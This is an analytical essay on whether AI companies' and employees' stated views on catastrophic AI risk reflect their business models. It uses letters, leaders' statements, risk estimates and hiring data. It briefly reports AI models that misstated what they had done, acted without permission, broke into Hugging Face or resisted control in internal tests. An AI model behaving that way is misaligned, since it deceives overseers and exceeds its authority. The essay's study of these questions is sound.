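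The other letter dates from September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm. More than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged him to sign it, saying that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks. Newsom vetoed the bill.

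OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill, so current employees who signed were publicly contradicting their employers. Their signatures are better evidence of sincere belief than those of people whose chief executive had signed the same letter. They are also evidence that staff don't simply repeat the company's position, although 100 volunteers from companies with many thousands of employees can't show how common such disagreement was.

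The signers of the SB 1047 letter include former employees, who aren't in the company's headcount, which makes signature rates harder to calculate. The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 has the same problem. An analyst should count former staff separately, because some may have left because they were worried, and adding them to their old employer's total could make its current staff look more worried than they are.

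## Company positions and leaders' statements

Surveys, interviews and signatures all concern what employees believe. The accusation also includes a more modest claim, that companies take public positions that suit their business, whatever their researchers think. This should be the easiest to confirm. "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", the letter that Jensen Huang promoted in July 2026, is a good first test because every company either signed it or didn't.

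### Who signed the open-weights letter

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has the full text of a letter published on July 24 and signed by 25 companies and groups. The signers asked Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to widen access to computing power. They accepted that nobody can recall weights after release, but argued that closed models can also leak or fail, and that relying on a few of them exposes everyone to "single points of failure". So even companies with an interest in openness talked about danger, though they attributed it to dependence on a few closed models rather than to the release of weights.

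At launch, the list of signers seemed to follow commercial interests. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the signers sold access to a closed frontier model. According to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, the three biggest companies that had not signed, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown on open weights. OpenAI and Google then signed over the weekend. Willison counted 235 companies on August 2, and Microsoft's page reported more than 270 a day later.

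The table scores the main developers on the prediction that those that depend on open models will sign and those that sell access to closed flagship models will not. Developers whose release codes are too old to rely on count as unclear, except Nvidia, which has a reason to sign anyway because it sells chips.

| Developer | Release policy, July 2026 | Signed? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Open (2024 code) | At launch | Hit |
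| Meta | Closed | At launch | Miss |
| Google | Mixed, closed flagship | Within days | Miss |
| OpenAI | Mixed, closed flagship | Within days | Miss |
| Anthropic | Closed | No | Hit |
| Amazon | Closed (2024 code) | By August 2 | Unclear |
| Mistral | Mixed (2024 code) | By August 3 | Unclear |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Mixed (2025 code) | By August 3 | Unclear |

On launch day, the prediction was right for four of the five developers with a clear score, but ten days later it was right for two. Whether it was wrong about Meta is also debatable, because Meta published a small open model 17 days after signing and presumably knew when it signed that it would.

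How the companies make money explains the signatures better than their release policies do. Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which signed, rent out computing power, and a customer who downloads a free model still needs machines to run it. Anthropic, which didn't sign, has no such business. But OpenAI signed, and its main business isn't renting out computers either. It is also easy to find an interest that fits each company's decision after seeing the list. For example, if Google and Amazon had not signed, their large investments in Anthropic would have explained that equally well.

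### Anthropic's reply

Despite the missing signature, Dario Amodei agreed with part of the letter in a reply that Anthropic published on July 27. He accepted that open weights widen access, help competition and give customers more control. He disputed the claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he feared that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years.

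He then listed three measures he did support: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs), and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. All three would help Anthropic. The first two would slow Chinese developers that undercut its prices, and the third would burden open models most if, as Amodei suspects, they are harder to make safe. The law firm Mishcon de Reya judged his cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies.

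In the reply, Amodei also took a position against Anthropic's interest by opposing a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models. He acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition. If he had only wanted to protect sales, he could have stayed silent and left the case for a ban to the officials who wanted one.

Another episode that summer fits the cynical account better. When the White House raised a security vulnerability, Anthropic disputed how serious it was. According to Axios, the dispute led to export controls that took its Fable and Mythos models offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic may have been right, but a company that warns about AI in general was playing down a danger in its own product, as a closed developer worried about sales would.

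### OpenAI on both sides

OpenAI is the hardest company to score. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Within days, OpenAI signed a letter defending such models. On July 28, it endorsed the employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

The two letters are compatible, since a company could favour publishing models well behind the frontier while wanting the option to slow work on the strongest ones. OpenAI's statement on the pacing letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, also left the timing vague, placing any need to slow down "at some point in the future".

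The less flattering explanation is that each letter pleased a different audience without requiring OpenAI to publish or delay a model. Software developers and much of the industry liked the first, and worried employees liked the second. Either a sincere company or an opportunistic one could have signed both letters, so the fair score is "unclear".

State legislation forces companies to be more specific. In July OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts safety bill that was weaker than the version Anthropic had backed weeks earlier. Anthropic's version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. If the two companies wanted regulation mainly to burden smaller rivals, both should have preferred the stronger version, but only Anthropic did. OpenAI may have cared more about its own costs, but that is a different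 explanation from regulatory capture.

### What leaders said, and when

The next table applies the predictions to individual leaders, using each employer's release policy on the date of the statement. Statements made before 2025 come from well-known interviews and public appearances.

| Leader and date | Employer's policy then | Statement | Predicted worry | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, July 2026 | Closed | Open models may be riskier because nobody can withdraw or monitor them | Higher | Hit |
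| Sam Altman, OpenAI, early 2025 | Closed | OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights | Higher | Miss |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, July 2026 | Mixed | Society may need AI development to slow so that it can prepare | Slightly higher | Hit |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, June 2026 | Mixed | Sellers of synthetic DNA should have to screen orders | Slightly higher | Unclear |
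| Elon Musk, xAI, March 2024 | Mixed | AI has perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance of ending humanity | Slightly higher | Unclear |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, July 2026 | Open; sells chips | The world needs both open and closed frontier models | Lower | Hit |
| Arthur Mensch, Mistral, April 2024 | Mixed | He doesn't believe in AGI, and compared talk of it to creating God | Slightly higher | Miss |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek, July 2024 | Open | DeepSeek will stay open, and secrecy gives only a temporary lead | Lower | Hit |

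That makes four hits, two misses and two unclear cases. If the theory had no value and each clear case were a coin toss, it would score at least four out of six about a third of the time:

*(15 + 6 + 1) ÷ 2⁶ = 22 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.34*

Even that flatters the exercise, since anyone choosing a different statement from each leader could get a different score.

Mensch counts as a miss because, two months before he spoke, Mistral had launched a closed flagship model and begun selling access to it. Most people think of Mistral as an open-weight developer, and if it were scored as one, its chief executive's indifference to AGI would be a hit. But scoring him by Mistral's reputation would be the sort of adjustment that lets the theory explain any result.

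Altman made his 2025 remark, quoted by Willison (2025), in a question-and-answer session on Reddit within two weeks of DeepSeek's release of R1, an open-weight model that competed with OpenAI's. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it was not releasing open models partly because Chinese firms might exploit its technology. DeepSeek's success gave OpenAI a commercial reason to reconsider. The remark counts against the prediction that closed developers describe open release as dangerous, but it fits the looser idea that companies change their views when the market changes.

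It is unclear whether Hassabis's statement reflects his company's business model, because leaders with different businesses signed it too. The Independent's *Sam Altman joins rivals in call to prevent AI-developed bioweapons* (2026) lists Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI among the signers. The proposed rules would apply to companies that sell DNA, so they would cost AI developers nothing.

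Huang's position suits Nvidia particularly well. Fortune (2026) reports that he has also called Chinese open models "excellent" and predicted that China would win the AI race, at a time when Nvidia wanted to sell more chips there. Liang's statements are harder to interpret because he was discussing competition and engineering culture, not catastrophe, and because China's leader, Xi Jinping, has also favoured openness, as Fortune notes. A Chinese executive who called open models dangerous would be going against both his government and his company's business model.

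Critics who focus on Anthropic's warnings overlook that Amodei's most convenient belief may be a reassuring one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wrote that the right choices could make AI's risks "very small", and rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei "has to take this position", because Anthropic could hardly justify building frontier models otherwise.

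### Musk before and after xAI

Elon Musk warned about AI long before he had an AI model to sell. In August 2014 he called it potentially "more dangerous than nukes", and that October he said at MIT that it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Tesla was then adding driver-assistance software to its cars, which gave him a reason to want people not to worry about AI. In January 2015 he gave $10 million for AI safety research, and in December he helped found OpenAI, partly because he distrusted Google's lead in AI. He left OpenAI's board in 2018.

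Musk's interests had changed by 2023. On March 9 he incorporated the company that became xAI, and less than two weeks later he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4. His new company could have kept hiring and buying chips during the pause, so the timing would fit a plan to catch up with competitors. But he had been saying much the same thing about AI for nine years, so his signature would have been unsurprising even without xAI.

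When Musk introduced xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but thought a pause unrealistic and so preferred to build it well himself. This is close to Amodei's reason for running Anthropic, and it suits Musk's business interests just as well as Amodei's reason suits his. Musk's estimates of the danger did not fall afterward. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10 or 20 percent, adding that the good outcomes probably outweighed the bad. Davalos (2024) reports in *OpenAI signs open letter to build AI responsibly* that Musk had sued OpenAI a few weeks earlier, accusing it of putting profit ahead of people.

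Elon Musk's support for SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed, is better evidence of his sincerity. In August 2024 he wrote that the state should probably pass it. The bill would have covered the largest models of both xAI and OpenAI, and he was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time, so his support was not entirely against his own interests. In 2026 SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, signed the open-weights letter, and Axios' December story "AI leaders beg" lists Musk among those who backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

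Musk's business can't have caused a fear that he had years before he started it, but it may have affected which remedies he favoured and when. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei says that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. All three men were concerned about AI before they started their companies, which makes it more likely that their beliefs shaped their businesses than the reverse.

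### Decisions that cost something

A statement about AI risk is stronger evidence of belief when an insincere person would have been unlikely to make it. By that standard, most of the statements in the table are weak evidence, because the speakers had little to lose by making them. Mensch may be a partial exception, since he is skeptical of AGI and investors pay well for talk of it.

Amodei has taken some positions that could cost Anthropic money. In his November essay he opposed letting a federal law block stricter state laws, and said that obeying AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits. An executive who wanted only to entrench his company would have asked for that protection. In February the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute with the US military. This hurt the company, but the dispute was about how governments might use AI, not about extinction. Axios argues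 that the stubbornness that isolated Anthropic also helped it become a leading AI company, and investors valued it at $965 billion three months after the blacklisting.

In the November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

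The delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks is slightly too low. The figure is far below six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues. The group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, pushing back full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

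A test of Anthropic's sincerity depends on how much it loses, which can be very different from the public benefit that these estimates measure. For example, if the next model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month (an invented figure), launching it six weeks late would cost Anthropic about $1.4 billion, even if the delay postponed dangerous AI by only two days.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about Anthropic's motive for the delay. RogerDearnaley thought the delay was sincere, noting that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another commenter noticed that the delay would end at about the time the new Congress took office. Better security would also protect Anthropic's most valuable property from theft. But announcing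 a fake delay would be risky because employees could expose it. Anthropic had also filed to sell shares a month earlier, so misleading investors about its plans could have legal consequences.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during testing. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. In July, OpenAI had also paused model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that Altman said he felt "viscerally", according to Axios.

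Self-interest explains OpenAI's decision to shelve the model at least as well as sincere concern does. Customers don't want software that misleads them and exceeds its instructions, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits. If a company that feared catastrophe had an 80 percent chance of shelving such a model, and a company that cared only about profit had a 60 percent chance, shelving it would raise the odds that the company was sincere by only a third. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost weeks of sales rather than years of work. Anthropic's delay would be better evidence of sincerity, because a company interested only in profit has less reason to hold back a model that hasn't misbehaved. But outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for its training schedule, whereas they could see that OpenAI didn't release the earlier model.

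### Why leaders are a poor guide to their staff

Even a sincere leader is only one person, and not a typical employee. Founders choose a company's purpose, while the people they hire may come for the salary, the computing power or the colleagues. Leaders also speak to officials, investors and courts, so they have reasons to adjust their stated views that an engineer answering an anonymous survey doesn't have.

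OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories of the open-weights letter, but they signed it within days. Their thousands of researchers can't all have changed their minds that quickly, so something other than staff opinion must have changed the companies' positions.

Leaders' warnings don't match employees' signatures very well either. The pacing letter had 63 signers from Meta and none from xAI on its first day, although Musk has warned about AI risk more than Mark Zuckerberg has. DeepSeek's Liang has said little in public about the dangers, but Chen Deli, a senior researcher there, told a conference in November 2025 that he expected AI's effect on society to be negative.

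OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told Reddit users that the company had been wrong about open weights, but added that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view".

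## Differences between colleagues at the same company

Altman's remark about disagreement at OpenAI suggests another way to test the accusation, because everyone there works under the same business model. If business models determined people's beliefs about AI risk, colleagues would largely agree and most disagreement would be between companies. A weaker influence would be harder to detect, since it could shift the average view at a company even if its staff still disagreed widely.

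### Estimates from named staff

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He posted that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Employees of several AI companies responded with their own views, some of which appear in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Later that month, Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected video statements from current and former staff. A Reuters story, published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, described the statements.

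Two other people with close knowledge of these companies gave much higher figures that autumn. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance that "we all die" at about 50 percent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but isn't on its staff, gave two estimates in a single lecture, both quoted in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026).

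| Person | Position | Estimate | Outcome | Time limit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | None reported |
| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff, OpenAI | Doesn't know | Literal extinction | None |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None |
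| Paul Christiano | OpenAI Foundation board | About 50% | AI takeover | If developers build AI as fast as they can |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI Foundation board | Maybe 20% | Misaligned AI leaves you dead, enslaved or unable to live normally | Within a year |

Hubinger's and Nanda's similar figures may reflect different levels of worry, depending on the period each man had in mind. If the danger were the same in every decade, a 10 percent risk over ten years would grow to 27 percent over thirty (1 − 0.9³). Someone who meant 10 percent over thirty years would expect only about 3.5 percent in the first ten. Both figures are also minimums, so either man's actual estimate could be much higher.

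Reports that repeat a researcher's estimate can drop or add conditions. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger thought current risks were low, which is a useful qualification. But the article also attaches the phrase "without proper safeguards" to his 10 percent estimate, a condition that doesn't appear in his post. A 10 percent risk if nobody takes precautions is much less alarming than a 10 percent risk that already accounts for the precautions people will probably take.

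Colleagues' estimates don't always refer to the same outcome. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". That could include disasters that most people survive, so it doesn't show that he is more worried than Hubinger. Axios adds that inside a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Wolfe declined to give any probability of extinction but wrote that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes. An analysis that included only numerical estimates would therefore leave out one of the more worried people at OpenAI.

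These figures are too few and too inconsistent to rank the companies. They count slightly against the idea that staff repeat an official estimate, because the companies don't seem to have one. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk was.

### Why low estimates are hard to find

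Few employees of these companies have publicly given a low estimate of the risk. Yann LeCun gave the best-known one while he was at Meta, which he has since left. He put the chance of extinction below 0.01 percent, a thousandth of Nanda's minimum.

Some colleagues are surely less worried. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February that most people at these companies "remain bullish" about steering the technology without damaging society, although it gave no count. It also quotes Hieu Pham of OpenAI, who had written that he finally felt "the existential threat". Hours before Coxon's resignation, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and was "honestly not sure".

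Someone who thinks extinction has a 1 percent chance has little reason to announce it, and might look callous for answering a colleague's fear with a small number. Journalists are also less likely to report it, and Palisade was looking for people who wanted to share their concerns. The public record therefore probably understates how much colleagues disagree. Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of claims about AI, similarly accepts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon could describe thinking that was common at the two companies, though "presumably not universal".

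Claims about what most insiders think can hide the same range. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), a summary of a CNN report, quotes an unnamed researcher who had recently left an AI company as saying that a majority "would say there's some chance of it killing everyone". That majority would include people who put the chance at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent.

### Arguments inside Anthropic and OpenAI

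*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story based on more than two dozen sources, is the most direct report of disagreement. The sources said that the companies' strongest unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, but others weren't convinced and said the companies should stop training new models entirely. Insiders also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

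Stopping training would hurt any company that sells access to its models, so at least some staff hold views that conflict with their employer's business. Rumours of a model too powerful to sell could serve as advertising, but some of these sources also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which would be unlikely to promote the company.

The story is weaker evidence about how many people hold each view. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 16,000 staff on LinkedIn in July. The two dozen sources would be roughly 0.15 percent of that total even if all were employees, and some were outsiders. Mills doesn't say how many came from each company or what jobs they did, so the people who wanted to stop training might all have been safety researchers, or nearly all have worked at one company. Anonymity lets employees speak more freely, but it also prevents readers from checking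 either possibility. The companies' replies, as Mills quotes them, describe their precautions and don't deny the disagreement.

People who agree about the danger can also disagree about whether to stop. Two engineers might both see a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, but one thinks a pause would save lives and the other thinks a less careful rival would overtake them. Motives vary too. Qureshi, summarizing a podcast about long off-the-record interviews with researchers at frontier labs, describes a "fractured landscape" that includes optimism, a belief that the technology is inevitable, and a hope of building humanity's successor.

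### A gap made entirely of job titles

Most of the staff who backed Coxon worked on safety. Fortune (2026) identifies two of them, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, as Anthropic safety researchers, and Hubinger leads a safety team. Coxon worked on pretraining, so the concern isn't confined to safety specialists. Still, the size of a company's safety team can affect both its staff's average level of worry and its number of signatures.

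Suppose that at two invented firms, X and Y, 80 percent of safety staff and 20 percent of everyone else are worried about catastrophe. Safety staff make up 30 percent of firm X and 5 percent of firm Y. The shares worried are then:

*firm X: (0.30 × 80%) + (0.70 × 20%) = 38%*

*firm Y: (0.05 × 80%) + (0.95 × 20%) = 23%*

The gap between the two employers is 15 points, as large as the toxicology surveys would lead us to look for, but people in the same role are equally likely to be worried at both firms. The whole gap comes from the difference in the size of the safety teams, multiplied by the difference between the roles (25 percent × 60 points = 15 points).

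An analyst can adjust for this by calculating each firm's average as if both had the same mix of jobs. If safety staff made up 17.5 percent of each firm, halfway between their actual shares, both averages would be 30.5 percent.

The business model could still affect beliefs through hiring. Firm X may have hired a large safety team because it sells to banks and hospitals that want reassurance, while firm Y sells advertising and saw less need for one. In that case the business model caused the whole gap, and adjusting for job removed the effect the analyst was looking for. The adjusted figure shows only whether people doing the same job differ by employer.

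Adjusting for job mix can even create a gap. Suppose instead that 38 of every 100 staff are worried at both firms, and that each firm's safety team is the same size as before and again 80 percent worried. Firm X's 30 safety staff include 24 of its worried people, leaving 14 among the other 70 staff, or 20 percent. Firm Y's five safety staff include only four, leaving 34 among the other 95, or about 36 percent. If the analyst gives both firms the same mix of jobs, firm Y's staff appear 13 points more worried than firm X's, although the same share is worried at both. This could happen if worried people prefer safety work and firm Y has few safety jobs.

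The safest course is to report the gap with and without adjusting for the size of the safety team, and to find out why the teams differ in size. If firm X's founders wanted a large team before they chose a business model, team size is a confounder and the adjusted gap is more informative. If the team grew to satisfy customers, the unadjusted gap is the better measure of the business model's total effect.

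### Country, seniority and access

Country is easier to separate from employer, because most people's nationality and early career come before their current job. But national averages may be too crude. The former researcher quoted by Slashdot said that fears about AI are a common topic at parties in Silicon Valley. If people absorb beliefs from friends at other companies, the city where they work could matter more than their employer, and researchers in the same city would come to hold similar beliefs whatever their companies sell.

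Seniority may matter as well. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quote Marks as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But some of Mills's sources felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Marks may have meant senior researchers, whose jobs differ from those of executives. Coxon offered another explanation, that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press. A survey that reached directors at one company and new graduates at another could show a gap between employers that was actually due to rank.

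In Field's survey, people more familiar with safety research tended to be more worried about AI risk. People gain some of this familiarity before they take a job and some while doing it, so an analyst who wants to adjust for it should ask what they knew before they joined.

Access to unreleased models is a different kind of factor, because the employer grants it. VandeHei and Allen argue that ignoring the warnings of people who have seen models the public hasn't would be reckless, though they also call those warnings impossible to validate. If staff at frontier companies worry more because of what they have seen, then their job changed their beliefs by giving them evidence. Access would then be what statisticians call a mediator, a step between cause and effect, and adjusting for it would remove part of the job's effect from the estimate.

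Access to the newest models wouldn't settle every disagreement. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) accepts that AI has made remarkable progress in mathematics, but argues that improving parts of a system under human direction is very different from self-sustaining improvement. A stronger model might not change his mind, because he doubts that this kind of system can invent new concepts at all. A survey within a company could compare people in the same role with and without access to the newest models. That would be more informative than comparing insiders with professors, because those two groups differ in many other ways.

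### Comparing variation within and between employers

Statisticians measure how spread out answers are with the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. When companies have equal numbers of staff, the total splits neatly into two parts:

*total variance = variance between company averages + average variance within companies*

If business models determined beliefs, nearly all the variance in beliefs would be between companies. For yes-or-no answers, the variance is the share who say yes multiplied by the share who say no. In the first example, if firms X and Y are the same size, 30.5 percent of all staff are worried, so the total variance is 0.305 × 0.695, or about 0.212. Each firm's average is 7.5 points from the overall average, so the variance between firms is 0.075², or about 0.0056, which is less than 3 percent of the total.

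If we picked one person at random from each firm, the two would give the same answer 56 percent of the time. Only the person from firm X would be worried in 29 percent of pairs, and only the person from firm Y in 14 percent. Knowing where people work would therefore be a poor guide to what any one of them believes. But a gap that explains only a small share of the variance can still matter, since at a company of 5,000 people, a 15-point gap means that 750 more people are worried.

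Small samples exaggerate the differences between companies. Suppose two companies have the same average estimate of the risk, and individual estimates typically fall about 15 points from that average. If an analyst surveyed ten people at each company, the two sample averages would still differ by at least seven points nearly a third of the time.

A proper comparison needs random samples of staff from each employer, including people with no interest in the subject. Everyone has to answer the same question about the same outcome and period. The survey has to keep each person's answer, because a company average doesn't show how much colleagues differ. It also has to record each person's role, rank, country and access to unreleased models. Those details could identify someone, such as the only senior safety researcher in a company's Paris office, so an independent body would have to hold the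 records and publish only the totals.

The number of companies surveyed matters as much as the number of people. Suppose the average estimates at three closed developers are 25, 12 and 11 percent, and those at three open-weight developers are 12, 10 and 8. The closed developers average 16 percent and the open ones 10, but most of this apparent support for the business-model theory comes from one company. Without the first company, the closed average is 11.5 percent and the gap shrinks from six points to 1.5. Surveying another thousand people there would make its 25 percent more precise, but wouldn't show whether the company was typical of closed developers.

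## How beliefs affect who joins and who leaves

If a company's staff put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent, the company may have hired people who already thought so. The standard account of this process in psychology comes from Benjamin Schneider, who argued in 1987 that an organization's behaviour depends mainly on the kind of people in it. As Jackson and Chung (2008) summarize his model in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, organizations attract people who resemble their members, hire the applicants who fit, and lose those who don't fit. Schneider called these steps attraction, selection and attrition, though all three are forms of selection in the broader sense.

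Suppose there are 10,000 AI researchers and 20 percent of them are worried about catastrophe. A company hires 5 percent of the worried researchers and 1 percent of the rest:

*worried staff: 2,000 × 5% = 100*

*other staff: 8,000 × 1% = 80*

*share of staff who are worried: 100 ÷ 180 ≈ 56%*

Of the 9,820 researchers who work elsewhere, 19 percent are worried. The gap is about 36 points, more than twice the largest gap we would expect from the toxicology surveys.

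No single step has to be very lopsided to produce this result. Perhaps 10 percent of the worried researchers apply and the company hires half of them, while 4 percent of the others apply and it hires a quarter. The steps multiply:

*odds that an employee is worried = odds in the whole field × application ratio × hiring ratio × staying ratio*

Each ratio is the rate for worried people divided by the rate for everyone else. In this example, the odds that someone in the field is worried are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The first two ratios are 2.5 and 2, and the last is 1 because nobody has left yet. Multiplying the field odds by the three ratios gives odds of 1.25, which means about 56 percent of the organization's researchers are worried.

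Early evidence for the first step was weak. In *Do People Make the Place?*, people received job offers from two organizations and accepted one. Those who chose one organization differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but not in any other psychological need measured. Beliefs about AI might matter more to someone choosing an AI company than personality does to someone choosing an ordinary employer. The same design would work well here. A survey could ask researchers with offers from both OpenAI and Anthropic about AI risk before they choose.

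### Founders who were already worried

Founders matter a great deal in Schneider's model because they set the goals that attract the first recruits, who then help choose the next ones. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both warned about AI before they helped found OpenAI. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" supports Dario Amodei's account of working on AI's risks by 2016. He wrote the paper that year with Chris Olah, another of Anthropic's founders, and others. It is about preventing accidents in AI systems and doesn't predict extinction.

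Ilya Sutskever signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI while he was OpenAI's chief scientist. That July he began co-leading a new team there to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that the company's only product would be a safe superintelligence and that its business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure.

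Here a belief clearly shaped a business model, since the founders decided what not to sell based on their views about safety. But similar fears led to different businesses. OpenAI began as an open nonprofit, Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Safe Superintelligence started with nothing for sale. A founder's worry therefore doesn't predict the business model very well, even when the worry came first.

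The timing is also weaker evidence in Sutskever's case than in Altman's or Musk's. He signed the extinction statement while working for a company that already sold access to AI models, so his signature shows that he held the belief before Safe Superintelligence existed, but not before he had a commercial interest in AI.

### Recruits who were already worried

Some employees also worked on AI risk before they took their current jobs. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic team leader who puts the risk of extinction above 10 percent, previously did research at MIRI. Benton (2026), who worked under him, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Hubinger had spent almost a decade on these problems, starting long before language models made money. Hubinger's concern therefore came before Anthropic's business, as Musk's came before xAI.

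Several organizations help people like Hubinger find such jobs. One is MATS, which funded Field and colleagues' interviews. Anthropic runs its own fellowship and has hired some of the fellows. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours has long encouraged people who fear AI to work on making it safe, and has advertised safety jobs at frontier companies. These efforts raise the application ratio. If a quarter of a company's recruits came from a fellowship where 90 percent were worried, and 20 percent of the other recruits were worried, 37.5 percent of all recruits would be worried.

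People who join a company because of their beliefs about AI risk mostly join safety teams, so the effect should be larger at companies that hire more safety researchers, whether or not those companies publish their models' weights. This fits what some of Field and colleagues' interviewees said, that "deep believers" leave academia for frontier labs, but it can't explain why a believer would take a job outside safety, such as sales engineer.

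Hiring is the hardest step to study because companies don't publish the opinions of applicants they reject. Anthropic has asked applicants to explain why they want to work there, which lets its recruiters favour people who share the founders' concerns. The question also gives applicants a reason to overstate their concern. To measure what applicants actually believe, a researcher would have to ask them separately and promise not to tell the company.

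### Where researchers move

The best public figures on staff moves come from two firms with something to promote. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, published a report (SignalFire, 2025) that advertises the software it uses to track workers. The report relied on LinkedIn profiles, which can be out of date. Zeki Data, a British data company, gave Fortune a newer analysis, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki used public information on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, and left out managers and non-technical staff.

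| Company | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) |

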